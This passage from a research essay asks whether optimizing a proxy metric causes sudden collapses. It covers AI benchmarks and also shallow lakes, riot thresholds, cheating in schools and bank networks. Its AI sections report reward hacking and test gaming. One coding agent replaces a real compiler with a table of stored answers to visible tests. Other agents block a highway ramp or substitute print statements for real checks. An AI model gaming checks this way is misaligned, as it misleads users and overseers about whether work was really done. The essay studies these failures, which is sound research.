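In *SpecBench*, the strongest models tend to show the smallest gaps, which is evidence against the idea that greater capability always makes a harmful switch more likely. *SpecBench* gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked in combination, as the specification required. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, passed more of the hidden ones.

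A good deal of this gap is ordinary incompetence. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate routine for each type of query and the routines could not work together. *SpecBench* does not count this as deliberate cheating, and finds that deliberate exploits are rare. The trend therefore partly reflects differences in how well agents can program.

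One of those rare exploits nevertheless looks very much like a phase transition. An agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

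The conflict with Pan and colleagues probably arises because honest work can earn the top score in some tasks but not in others. In *SpecBench*, a complete program passes every test, and a more capable agent is more likely to write one. On the highway ramp, honest driving scores less than blocking the ramp, and extra capability helps the agent discover this. Wu and Tang's models fall between these cases, because a model had little to gain from cheating on problems it could solve often enough. Crossing a capability threshold could therefore widen the gap or narrow it. For example, a model might cheat while a task is too hard for it and stop once it can do the work.

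*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) seems at first to show a third pattern, in which the proxy rises and the target doesn't move. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. The smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Their measure of true reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero.

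The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 50% to about 7% after training, but its average score fell only from +0.10 to +0.03. The model had stopped answering most questions, and missing answers count as zero. Its share of wrong answers therefore fell too, from 40% to about 4%. A client who needed a yes or a no would have noticed the collapse. The share of correct answers began falling early and over several checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, on a set of 84 questions. Sahoo and Shenk also point out that the model's answers had grown to the maximum permitted length, which may have cut off the final line. They ran the experiment only once.

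### Is the sharpness an artefact of measurement?

A measure can hide a collapse, but it can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about language models' abilities, some of which had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 90% and then to 99% raises its success on whole problems from 11% to 35% and then to 90%.

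The replies have not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against training loss (a model's error in predicting text) instead of model size. Performance on two multiple-choice exams still began to improve only below a certain loss, even when the researchers used continuous measures such as the probability of the correct choice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some discontinuities might be real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that choosing a measure also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. The same applies to harm, since people stuck on a ramp care about their journey time even if another measure gives a smoother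 curve.

The objection about all-or-nothing measures hardly applies to the merging car, because commute time is continuous and no pass mark turns a small change into a large one. More importantly, the behaviour changes in kind. Smaller agents merge and larger agents don't, and anyone watching the simulation could see this without plotting a reward. The move from real checks to print statements in Wu and Tang's experiment is also a visible change in kind.

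The COVID-19 case is weaker because the larger agent uses the same five stages and only tightens the rules earlier, which could lie at the far end of a gradual shift in timing. For the other two transitions in traffic, Pan and colleagues report a sharp fall in the target but do not describe what the agents did, so the behaviour may have changed in kind or only in degree.

Even for the car, how sudden the change looks depends on the choice of axis and the number of model sizes. If ten model sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across a factor of 10,000, each would be almost three times as large as the one before, so a change that looks instantaneous on the plot could happen gradually between two neighbouring sizes. The agents used to test the detectors, 10 to 23 per task, cannot fill these gaps because the experimenters left out any agent whose performance seemed ambiguous.

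Random variation between training runs complicates this further. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models trained on the same data with the same settings can show either a sudden improvement or a linear one as they grow, depending on the random seed. It argues that at a given size some runs learn a skill and others don't, and that only the probability of learning it changes gradually. The same could be true of stopping on the ramp. Each agent would either merge or stop, while the chance of getting one that stops rose steadily with size. Experimenters could then get a warning, but only by training many agents at each size and looking for the occasional one that stops.

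## The case that societies and ecosystems tip

Few experiments on agents and language models ease the pressure after the target has fallen to see whether it recovers. Ecologists have had more chance to observe what happens when pressure eases, because polluted lakes can stay murky for years after the pollution has dropped. They attribute this to feedback within the lake that keeps it in whichever state it has reached. If gaming a metric works similarly, restoring the old incentives may not bring back the old behaviour.

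### How a shallow lake gets stuck

Scheffer and colleagues use three assumptions to explain how a shallow lake tips. Nutrients such as phosphorus make the water murkier, because algae feed on them. Plants on the lake bed make the water clearer, because they take up nutrients, hold down the sediment and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. The plants die out once the water is too murky.

Some invented numbers show how this produces two states. Suppose murkiness equals the nutrient level in a bare lake and half the nutrient level in a lake with plants, and that plants cannot live above a murkiness of 10. As nutrients rise from 8 to 18, murkiness in the planted lake rises only from 4 to 9. When nutrients reach 21, murkiness would be 10.5, so the plants die and murkiness jumps to 21. If nutrients then fall back to 18, murkiness is 18 instead of 9, and plants still cannot grow. They return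 only when nutrients fall to 10. At nutrient levels between 10 and 20, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

Murkiness gives little warning of the jump. As nutrients rise, the lake can recover only from smaller and smaller disturbances, a loss of what Scheffer and colleagues call resilience. Suppose a storm stirs up sediment and adds 3 to the murkiness. At a nutrient level of 12, the planted lake's murkiness rises from 6 to 9, and the lake recovers. At a nutrient level of 18, murkiness rises from 9 to 12, the plants die, and murkiness climbs to 18 and stays there after the storm has passed.

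When an ecosystem collapses, people tend to blame the most conspicuous event, such as a storm or a disease. On Caribbean reefs, fishing had removed many of the fish that eat algae, and sea urchins had taken over the grazing. After a hurricane in 1981, the urchins kept the algae down while the coral grew back. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the coral. The disease is easy to blame, but it might have done much less harm if there had been more fish on the reefs.

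### How strong the feedback has to be

Positive feedback does not always create a second state. Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model for an unwanted quantity x, such as the nutrients held in algae:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which the lake loses them, and r is the strength of recycling within the lake, which switches on around x = h. A larger p makes the switch more abrupt. The lake can have two stable states only if, at some value of x, recycling increases faster with x than losses do.

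When b, r and h are all 1 and p = 2, recycling increases at most 0.65 times as fast as losses, so x rises smoothly with a, though faster than it would without the feedback. With p = 8, recycling increases up to twice as fast as losses. As a rises, x increases gradually to 0.77, then jumps to 1.64 when a passes 0.66. It drops back only when a falls below 0.39.

Both versions contain the same kind of feedback, but only one tips. Scheffer and colleagues therefore warn that neither a feedback nor a large shift proves that a system has two stable states. In their view, the best cases combine repeated shifts, studies of the feedback, and a model showing that the feedback could explain the field data.

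### Lake Veluwe and 902 other lakes

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which averages 1.5 metres deep, is one of the better documented cases. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that its underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when it was below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two thirds. Chlorophyll, a measure of algae, soon fell from peaks of over 200 micrograms per litre to around 50. But the water stayed murky because the wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up sediment. The whole lake cleared only around 1996, after commercial fishing reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

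However, the recovery did not happen in one jump, because for about ten years the water was clear over the plants in the shallows and murky in the deeper parts. Ibelings and colleagues had to estimate 1960s plant cover from counts of plant-eating birds, and they concede that field data alone cannot formally establish cause and effect.

A more recent study of 902 lakes in Denmark and North America looked for two states and did not find them. If lakes stay either clear or murky for years, averaging several years of data should separate them into two groups. Instead, averaging made algae easier to predict from nutrients alone, and nutrients explained over 80% of the variation in five-year averages of algae. Davidson and Sayer add that sediment from three shallow lakes records decades of gradual biological change before the plants disappeared.

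The two camps also disagree about the remedy. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments in which temporarily removing fish cleared lakes permanently, provided nutrient levels were not too high. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Graeber, who worked on the 902-lake study, says that managing the fish cannot stabilize a lake in the long term and that only a lasting cut in nutrients will. Graeber and colleagues limit their conclusion to temperate lakes.

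This is a serious challenge to the textbook example of tipping. But the study measured algae, and in Lake Veluwe the algae responded promptly to the cut in phosphorus while the plants and water clarity lagged for years. Someone who surveyed only the algae there could have missed most of the hysteresis. A regulator could make the same mistake with a metric by watching the quantity that recovers quickly instead of the one people care about.

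### Granovetter's crowd

In a society, the feedback can come from people who do what they see others doing. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, somebody would still break a window, but nobody would join in. Newspapers would report a riot by radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

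The altered crowd has a second stable state. If all 100 people were already rioting, each would see 99 others rioting, which is enough to meet every threshold, so nobody would have a reason to stop.

Thresholds spaced exactly one apart are contrived, but Granovetter finds a similar jump when thresholds follow an ordinary bell curve. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or less. If a share r is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, so the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot stops at six people or fewer, but just above that, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is the same, but the wider spread gives just enough people low thresholds for the riot to grow past the point where it used to stop.

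Real people are less exact about their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) makes the chance of joining rise gradually around each person's threshold. At one setting, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so one missing person rarely stops the riot. The outcome depended much less on the exact make-up of the crowd. However, crowds could still get stuck at a level of participation that did not reflect what their members wanted, and a crowd with too few instigators could now start rioting by chance. So one person probably doesn't decide what a real crowd does, but the crowd could still have two stable states.

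### Conventions and neighbourhoods

Experimenters have pushed real groups over such a threshold. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, randomly assigned people to groups in which everyone could interact with everyone else. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the experimenters paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, the experimenters' confederates pushed for another. Minorities of less than 25% failed, while those that reached the critical size consistently overturned the norm.

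In a group of 20, each extra confederate adds about five percentage points, so 25% is a rough figure and may differ in other settings. The participants also earned money for agreeing, whatever they agreed on, so they had little reason to defend the old norm. People who profit from gaming a metric do have a reason to defend it. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018) lists active resistance, rival minorities and a lack of contact between people among the things that can defeat even a large enough minority.

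Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with populations of language-model agents. The agents arrived at shared conventions without central coordination, and committed minorities could overturn them. The size of the minority required varied from model to model, so the 25% figure from the human experiment does not apply to AI systems in general.

Evidence from neighbourhoods is more contested. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how a neighbourhood could become segregated once its minority share passed a tipping point, because each white family that left made others more likely to leave. Using US census data from 1970 to 2000, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) found such a point in most cities, at minority shares between 5% and 20%. Easterly (2009) found that Schelling's model largely failed in data from the same decades, since whites left mostly white neighbourhoods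 faster than mixed ones.

Both findings could be true. Each city could have a jump at a particular minority share, on top of a broader movement out of white neighbourhoods that is unrelated to tipping. But the jump alone would not show that there are two stable states, for the reason Scheffer and colleagues give about lakes. There is also a theoretical difficulty. According to Macy and Evtushenko, Bruch and Mare found in 2006 that segregation in Schelling's model became unstable when families responded gradually to a changing neighbourhood instead of at a fixed cut-off.

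### When gaming feeds on itself

Gaming a metric can tip if people gain more from it when their rivals do it too. Granovetter describes two ways an action might become more worthwhile as more people take it. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, because the police can catch only so many people. And when more young people go to college, employers come to expect higher qualifications, so those who would rather not go find it harder to get a job without a degree. Cheating on a metric could spread for either reason, since inspectors have limited time and honest schools look worse as others inflate their scores.

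Suppose a ministry oversees 100 schools and can investigate ten cheating schools a year. Each school caught loses 5 units of money. Thirty schools cheat whatever the incentives, and the other seventy cheat only if it pays. If one of the seventy cheated, it would be the 31st cheat, with a 10 in 31 chance of being caught and an expected loss of 1.6 units. As long as cheating earns a bonus of only 1 unit, all seventy stay honest.

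The ministry now raises the bonus, so that cheating earns 2. The 31st school starts cheating, which lowers the risk for the 32nd, and this continues until all 100 are cheating. By then the expected loss from cheating has fallen to 0.5. If the ministry cuts the bonus back to 1, the schools keep cheating, because the bonus is still larger than the expected loss. It would have to cut the bonus below 0.5 to get the 70 schools to stop. Alternatively, it could investigate every school for a year or so and then return to ten investigations, much as lake managers remove fish.

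Not all gaming reinforces itself like this. If every school inflates its grades, universities may stop trusting grades, and a school then gains less by inflating them further. Doping could reinforce or limit itself, because as more rivals dope, it gets harder to win without drugs, but drugs also bring a smaller advantage. Whether a metric is likely to tip therefore depends on which effect is stronger, not just on whether people game it.

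Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008) estimated the strength of the feedback for student cheating, using violations self-reported by students at the three main US military academies from the classes of 1959 to 2002. Each additional cheater led an estimated 0.61 to 0.75 other students to cheat. Those students influenced others in turn, bringing the estimated total to between 2.6 and 3.9 cheaters for each original one.

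This feedback is strong but too weak to cause tipping. Each cheat recruits fewer than one other on average, so the chain dies out. As in the lake model with p = 2, feedback amplifies the response but the curve stays smooth. If higher stakes tempted ten more students to cheat, the academy would end up with 26 to 39 more cheats, and easing the stakes would reverse the increase. However, an average over four decades could hide periods or places in which each cheat recruited more than one other, and these institutions had strict honour codes. The evidence for tipping would be stronger if an institution restored the old stakes and the cheating carried on, with no other change to explain it.

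### Thousands of experiments and few thresholds

Ecologists have enough data to ask how common thresholds are. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) collected 36 meta-analyses with 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertilizer, fishing, land use and other pressures. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. The researchers then looked for two signs of a threshold.

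If ecosystems cross their thresholds at different pressures, the spread of their responses should widen where some have crossed and others have not. The spread changed significantly in eight of the 36 meta-analyses, but in three of these it widened only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it narrowed. The other three were consistent with a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals, and of fertilizer on the respiration of microbes. If ecosystems have two distinct states, their responses should also fall into two clusters, but none of the 36 meta-analyses showed any sign of this.

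When the researchers pooled all the data, the spread widened, but only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. They call this a sledgehammer effect, because strong enough pressure will transform any system.

They also tried their tests on artificial data with known thresholds. The tests worked well on clean data, except where gradual and abrupt responses were mixed. Even modest noise soon made them miss thresholds, and the test for two clusters failed completely at moderate noise. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that thresholds are hard to find than that they don't exist. Hillebrand recalls in Springer Nature Communities' *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change* that reviewers of the first version made the same point, which led to a more careful interpretation.

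In their reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) argue that pooling ecosystems with different thresholds can hide all of them, and that failing to find thresholds this way does not invalidate the evidence from individual cases. (Whether local breaks still matter once they average out is a separate dispute.) They add that people can use a threshold without knowing where it is. In behavioural experiments, people who took fish or other resources from a common stock avoided a threshold when they knew one existed.

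Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) answered that the list of individual cases is probably biased, because a study that finds no threshold is hard to publish on its own. So nobody knows what share of ecosystems the known cases represent. They also pointed out that the participants in those experiments knew in advance that a threshold existed and what crossing it would do, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know.

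Their other objection, which is close to Goodhart's law, is that a published threshold becomes a number to aim for. When scientists give a range for a sustainable catch, governments tend to set fishing quotas near the top of it, and farmers often use pesticides at the highest permitted dose even where half would be enough. Hillebrand and colleagues also worry that people watching for a sudden collapse will overlook equally serious damage that builds up slowly.

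Lade and colleagues are right that the pooled data cannot rule out tipping in a particular lake. Hillebrand and colleagues are also right that a collection of striking cases cannot show that tipping is normal. There is even less evidence on thresholds in metrics, with no comparable body of experiments and hardly any well-studied cases.

The term has nevertheless become popular in the social sciences. In *Social tipping points everywhere?*, Milkoreit (2023) reviewed research that treats social tipping points as a way of tackling climate change, and warned that researchers were overusing the concept. Rapid change alone does not justify the label. If gaming spreads quickly through a school system after the stakes rise, the system may have tipped, or each school may have responded separately to the same bonus. In the second case, withdrawing the bonus could reverse the damage.

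## The case that many local breaks add up to a smooth whole

Even if each of a country's thousands of schools can tip, they need not tip together. If some give up real teaching under mild pressure and others hold out until the pressure is severe, the national average falls gradually. Brook and colleagues argued in 2013 that life on land behaves like this. Whether schools, banks or companies do depends on how much their breaking points differ and on how strongly each break pushes the others toward breaking.

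### Why continents should not tip together

Brook and colleagues accept that individual forests, lakes and grasslands can shift abruptly. Such shifts are more likely to produce a sharp bend in a worldwide total, such as the carbon that land ecosystems absorb, if ecosystems everywhere respond alike, changes in one region spread quickly to others, and the pressure is uniform. They examine climate change, land use, habitat fragmentation and species loss, and conclude that none of these meets the conditions.

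Land use is their clearest example. Grazing cattle on native grassland changes an ecosystem far less than clearing a forest for pasture, and most landscapes end up as a mixture. Over the past half-century, worldwide plant growth has stayed fairly stable even as human land use reached a record high. Links between continents are also weak. Oceans and mountains stop most species, and changing vegetation releases little carbon dioxide compared with fossil fuels and deforestation.

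Climate change fits this argument less well. Brook and colleagues cite models in which the Amazon might turn to savanna above 3 to 4°C of warming, and an estimate that boreal forests might shift between 3 and 5°C. These ranges overlap, so two very large forests could shift within a degree or so of each other. But they argue that temperature and rainfall will change unevenly from region to region, which would spread the shifts out.

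They also give exceptions. Farms in the western United States fed growing flocks of migrating snow geese, which damaged ecosystems in the Arctic. At the end of the Triassic period, coral reefs seem to have vanished suddenly all over the world, probably because a huge release of carbon dioxide had warmed and acidified the oceans. The reefs all faced nearly the same pressure and responded in the same way.

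A total can change smoothly even when there is a great deal of damage. Brook and colleagues estimate that people have already caused a shift in perhaps four fifths of the world's ecosystems. They also warn against summing up such a varied world in one number. The worldwide count of species is falling, yet about two thirds of regions may have gained species on balance, because people have introduced more species than have died out there.

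In the same journal issue, *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* (Lenton and Williams, 2013) takes a different view. Lenton and Williams agree that local ecosystems interact only weakly and that past global tipping did not start in them. But they say global tipping did occur, though rarely, in the coupled dynamics of the whole planet. They add that evolutionary innovations have also transformed the Earth.

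This reply does not refute the averaging argument, but it limits what the argument can prove. Differences between forests offer little protection if the atmosphere or ocean they all depend on changes state. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (Lenton, 2019) reports mounting evidence that events such as the loss of the Amazon rainforest and of the West Antarctic ice sheet are interconnected. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report* concludes that interactions between such systems tend to destabilize them. In the case of proxies, differences between schools may likewise offer little protection if the schools share something that can fail, such as an exam board. An innovation, in this case a new way of gaming the exam, could lower every school's threshold at once.

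### How much coupling an average can absorb

Suppose each school abandons real teaching when the pressure on it passes the school's own threshold. If schools ignore one another, the share that has broken at pressure p is simply F(p), the share whose threshold is p or less. Now suppose that every break adds to the pressure on the rest, perhaps because parents compare scores. When a share x has broken, each school feels a pressure of p + Jx, where J is the strength of the coupling. The broken share therefore settles where

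x = F(p + Jx).

Granovetter's riot is the special case with p = 0 and J = 1.

To see when x can jump, raise the pressure slightly. Let f be the density of thresholds at the pressure schools currently feel, so that a small rise of one hundredth breaks a share f/100 of them directly. Each of these schools adds to the pressure on the others and breaks Jf more on average, each of which breaks another Jf, and so on. The total response per unit of pressure is

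f(1 + Jf + (Jf)² + …) = f/(1 − Jf).

If J times the peak density of thresholds is below 1, each chain of breaks dies out and the broken share rises smoothly. If it is above 1, a chain can sustain itself and the share can jump.

In the following example, thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their peak density is 1/(0.2√(2π)), or about 2, so the critical coupling is about 0.50. The table gives the share of schools that have broken.

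| Pressure | No coupling | J = 0.3 | J = 0.8, pressure rising | J = 0.8, pressure falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 8% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Without coupling, the share of broken schools rises from 16% at a pressure of 0.8 to 84% at 1.2. With coupling of J = 0.3, each break causes about 0.6 others where thresholds are most crowded. This makes the steepest part of the curve about two and a half times as steep, but there is still no jump. At J = 0.8, the share jumps from 17% to 99% at a pressure of about 0.67, and the schools recover only once pressure falls to about 0.53. Someone who had measured thresholds one school at a time would have expected 7% of schools to be broken at a pressure of 0.7.

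Physicists know this as the random-field Ising model, which they first used for magnets. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, reviews its use for strikes, markets and trust between banks. For normally distributed thresholds he puts the critical coupling at about 2.5 standard deviations, and he concludes that stability "requires diversity". (The figure of 2.5 is right when J multiplies the broken share, as it does here. Bouchaud's own variable runs from −1 to +1, for which his equations give half as much.)

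All three of Brook and colleagues' conditions appear in this model. J represents the links between regions, and similar responses correspond to a small standard deviation in the thresholds. Uneven pressure has the same effect as more widely spread thresholds. If the pressure on each school also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.15, the effective spread is √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25, and the critical coupling rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

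Whether the jump occurs depends on the number of connections as well as their strength. Bouchaud notes that the jump disappears if people influence only their two neighbours on a line, or only three others in a regular branching network. It can occur in such a network when each person has four or more neighbours.

Just below the critical coupling, breaks come in clusters. If each break causes an average of Jf others, the average cluster contains 1/(1 − Jf) schools, which is 2.5 when Jf is 0.6 and 10 when Jf is 0.9. If a ministry saw schools failing in larger and larger groups without a matching rise in the stakes, it would have some reason to suspect that the next group could be very large.

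### How strong is the coupling between people?

The estimates for cheating at the US military academies put them on the smooth side of the limit, but not far from it. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of coupling in falling European birth rates, the spread of mobile phones and the fading of applause after concerts. They compared how steep each change was at its fastest with how long it took. If countries differed only in the variety of people's preferences, a change that took half as long would be twice as steep. Close to the critical coupling, the model predicts it would be only about 1.6 times as steep.

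The steepness varied with the duration to the power −0.62 for birth rates, −0.71 for phones and −0.64 for applause, close to the model's −2/3 and some way from −1. Some applause also stopped all at once, as the model predicts for strong imitation. The data are noisy, and other processes might produce similar exponents, but the results suggest that the coupling in ordinary social life can approach the critical value and sometimes exceed it. US crime statistics were inconclusive because the states differed too little.

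Politics may also cross a threshold. In *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate* (2026), Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner fitted a related model to US House elections and found a transition to polarization, with hysteresis, above a critical level of campaign spending.

All this assumes that pressure rises slowly enough for the broken share to settle at each level of pressure. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that ecosystems can withstand a slow change but shift when a change of the same size happens quickly. A ministry that triples the stakes in one year could therefore get a worse result than one that triples them over ten years, even with the same schools.

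### A gradual decline can be hard to reverse

Averaging many local shifts removes the jump from the total, but the damage is no easier to undo. Van Nes and Scheffer (2005), in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, simulated rows of patches that differed in conditions such as soil fertility or water level. When nothing passed between the patches, each shifted at its own level of stress and the total changed gradually. The total still showed hysteresis because each patch did, so reversing the change required reducing stress below the level that had caused it.

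Suppose that the uncoupled schools in the example recover only when pressure falls 0.4 below the level that broke them. As pressure rises to 1.2, the share of broken schools rises smoothly to 84%. If the ministry then eases the pressure to 0.8, none of them recover, although only 16% were broken at that level on the way up. At 0.6, half of all schools are still broken. If the ministry had seen only the effects of rising pressure, it might well have thought that easing the pressure would bring the share back down along the same curve.

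When seeds or nutrients could move between patches, the arrangement of good and bad patches mattered more than van Nes and Scheffer had expected. If conditions varied at random from patch to patch, the whole row still tended to collapse together, with almost as much hysteresis as in a row of identical patches. If conditions changed steadily from one end to the other, the response was gradual and the hysteresis much smaller. So variation among patches does not guarantee a smooth total when neighbours influence each other. If the same holds for schools, a country with strong and weak schools in every district is less protected from a sudden nationwide break than the national spread of thresholds suggests.

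Real landscapes rarely flip all at once. *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world* (Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt, 2021) shows that a region can pass a tipping point and change only in part. In its models, a boundary forms between the old state and the new, and comes to rest where local conditions favour neither. An Earth with ice only at the poles is an example, whereas a simple climate model without geography allows only an ice-free Earth or a completely frozen one. If heat or water moves too easily for the size of the region, however, the boundary no longer fits and the partly changed state disappears.

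Some ecosystems also rearrange themselves under stress. Dry grassland, for example, can break up into spots or stripes of vegetation. In *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation*, Rietkerk, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2021) argue that these patterns can be a sign of resilience, although ecologists had often read them as a warning of collapse. In Utrecht University's *Climate change tipping points*, Rietkerk says that many patterns can be stable under the same conditions, so the ecosystem has more possible outcomes than survival or desert.

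The protection works differently across ecosystems. Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems*, found that in their models drylands could form protective patterns on their own, whereas humid savannas needed uneven terrain.

These results come mostly from models, and they depend on effects weakening with distance, as when a patch of grass affects the next patch more than one a hundred kilometres away. Distance doesn't separate schools that compete in one national league table, or companies in one online market, in this way, so geography probably protects them much less.

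### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Coupling can only make things worse in the school model, but connections between banks can help, because they divide a loss among more creditors. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that dense connections make a financial system more stable as long as shocks are small enough. When shocks exceed a certain size, the same connections spread the damage and make the system more fragile. They call this change "a form of phase transition".

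A hypothetical example with ten banks shows how this can happen. Each bank can absorb a loss of 10, and one defaults. In the dense network, the defaulting bank owes equal amounts to all nine others. In the divided network, the banks form two separate groups of five, and the defaulting bank owes equal amounts to the other four in its group. Depositors bear any loss that the creditor banks cannot absorb.

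| Size of default | Other banks that fail, dense network | Other banks that fail, divided network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 4 |
| 85 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 9 | 4 |

For defaults between 40 and 90, the dense network saves four banks. Above 90, it destroys five that the divided network would have saved. A regulator who had seen only defaults below 90 would have had good reason to encourage more connections.

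This suggests that weak links are not always safer. Schools that lend each other teachers might get through a bad year that would break an isolated school, but a shortage across the whole country would leave them with nobody to lend. How a system has handled many small failures is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a large one.

Banks also won't reliably choose a safe number of links. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues (2013) find that banks consider how their lending and risk-taking affect their immediate creditors, but not the effects on the rest of the network.

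### What makes institutions break together

A shared metric can both increase the coupling between schools and narrow the spread among them. When every school uses the same exam, a coaching trick that works in one school works in all of them, and when a league table ranks the schools, one school's inflated score puts pressure on the others. National stakes also reduce local variation in pressure. But a common exam also lets the ministry compare schools and notice suspicious results, which discourages gaming.

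Shared regulation can work in a similar way. Suppose every bank must sell risky assets once its capital falls below 8%. The first bank to sell pushes prices down, which lowers its rivals' capital and may force them to sell too. If most banks hold just over 8%, a small fall in prices can bring them all to the limit. Hillebrand and colleagues' warning about published limits applies here too. A rule that raised every bank's cushion well above its likely losses would have the opposite effect, so shared rules are not always dangerous.

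AI could become another source of uniformity if many institutions rely on the same algorithm or the same few models, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose that schools use AI tutors, and that each school's threshold is the pressure at which its tutor stops teaching and starts drilling students for the exam. Suppose also that three quarters of the variance in these thresholds comes from the choice of model and one quarter from local circumstances.

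While the schools use many different models, the standard deviation is 0.2 and a coupling of 0.3 does not cause a jump. If they all switch to one model, the variation due to the choice of model disappears. This halves the standard deviation to 0.1 and the critical coupling to 0.25, so a coupling of 0.3 now causes a jump. If the chosen model has an average threshold, the broken share rises from about 3% at a pressure of 0.8 to about 90% at 0.86.

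The ministry would also find it harder to predict when this would happen, because the weaknesses of individual models average out when many are in use, whereas the timing with a single model depends on that model's threshold. If the ministry knows only how thresholds vary across models in general, there is about a one-in-three chance that the jump will come at a pressure below 0.68 or above 1.03.

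The numbers are invented, but AI models do differ in how readily they exploit a loophole. In the Wordle experiment, three models came to rely on the loophole and two never used it. Institutions that shared one of these models would have tended to behave alike, but they would not have failed together if they had been spread across all five. Buying from different companies may add less variety than it seems to if the companies train their models on much the same data and reward them similarly.

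A single model can be the better choice if it is much sturdier than the rest. If its average threshold were 1.3 instead of 1, the jump would come only at a pressure of about 1.16, when nearly all the schools in the varied system would already have broken. But the varied system gives more warning. At a coupling of 0.3, 8% of its schools have broken at a pressure of 0.7 and 28% at 0.8, so the ministry can see the damage while most schools are still teaching.

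## What decides whether the target levels off, declines or collapses

The school model assumed a breaking point for each school. Whether optimizing a single proxy leads to a breaking point depends largely on the proxy's errors, especially how common very large ones are and whether they favour bad options. It also depends on what the optimizer can do and whether anyone can correct the proxy during optimization.

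### Errors that are independent of the target

Suppose a company hires people by test score, and each score is ability X plus luck Z, which are independent and normally distributed. As with the lucky pupils, expected ability rises by the same amount with each extra point of score, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points. If the standard deviation is 10 points for ability and 5 for luck, expected ability rises by 0.8 points per point of score.

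The correlation between score and ability still weakens at the top, from 0.89 among all candidates to 0.53 among the top 1%, whose scores are too similar to tell them apart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. A weakening correlation among top scorers therefore does not prove that the target is falling.

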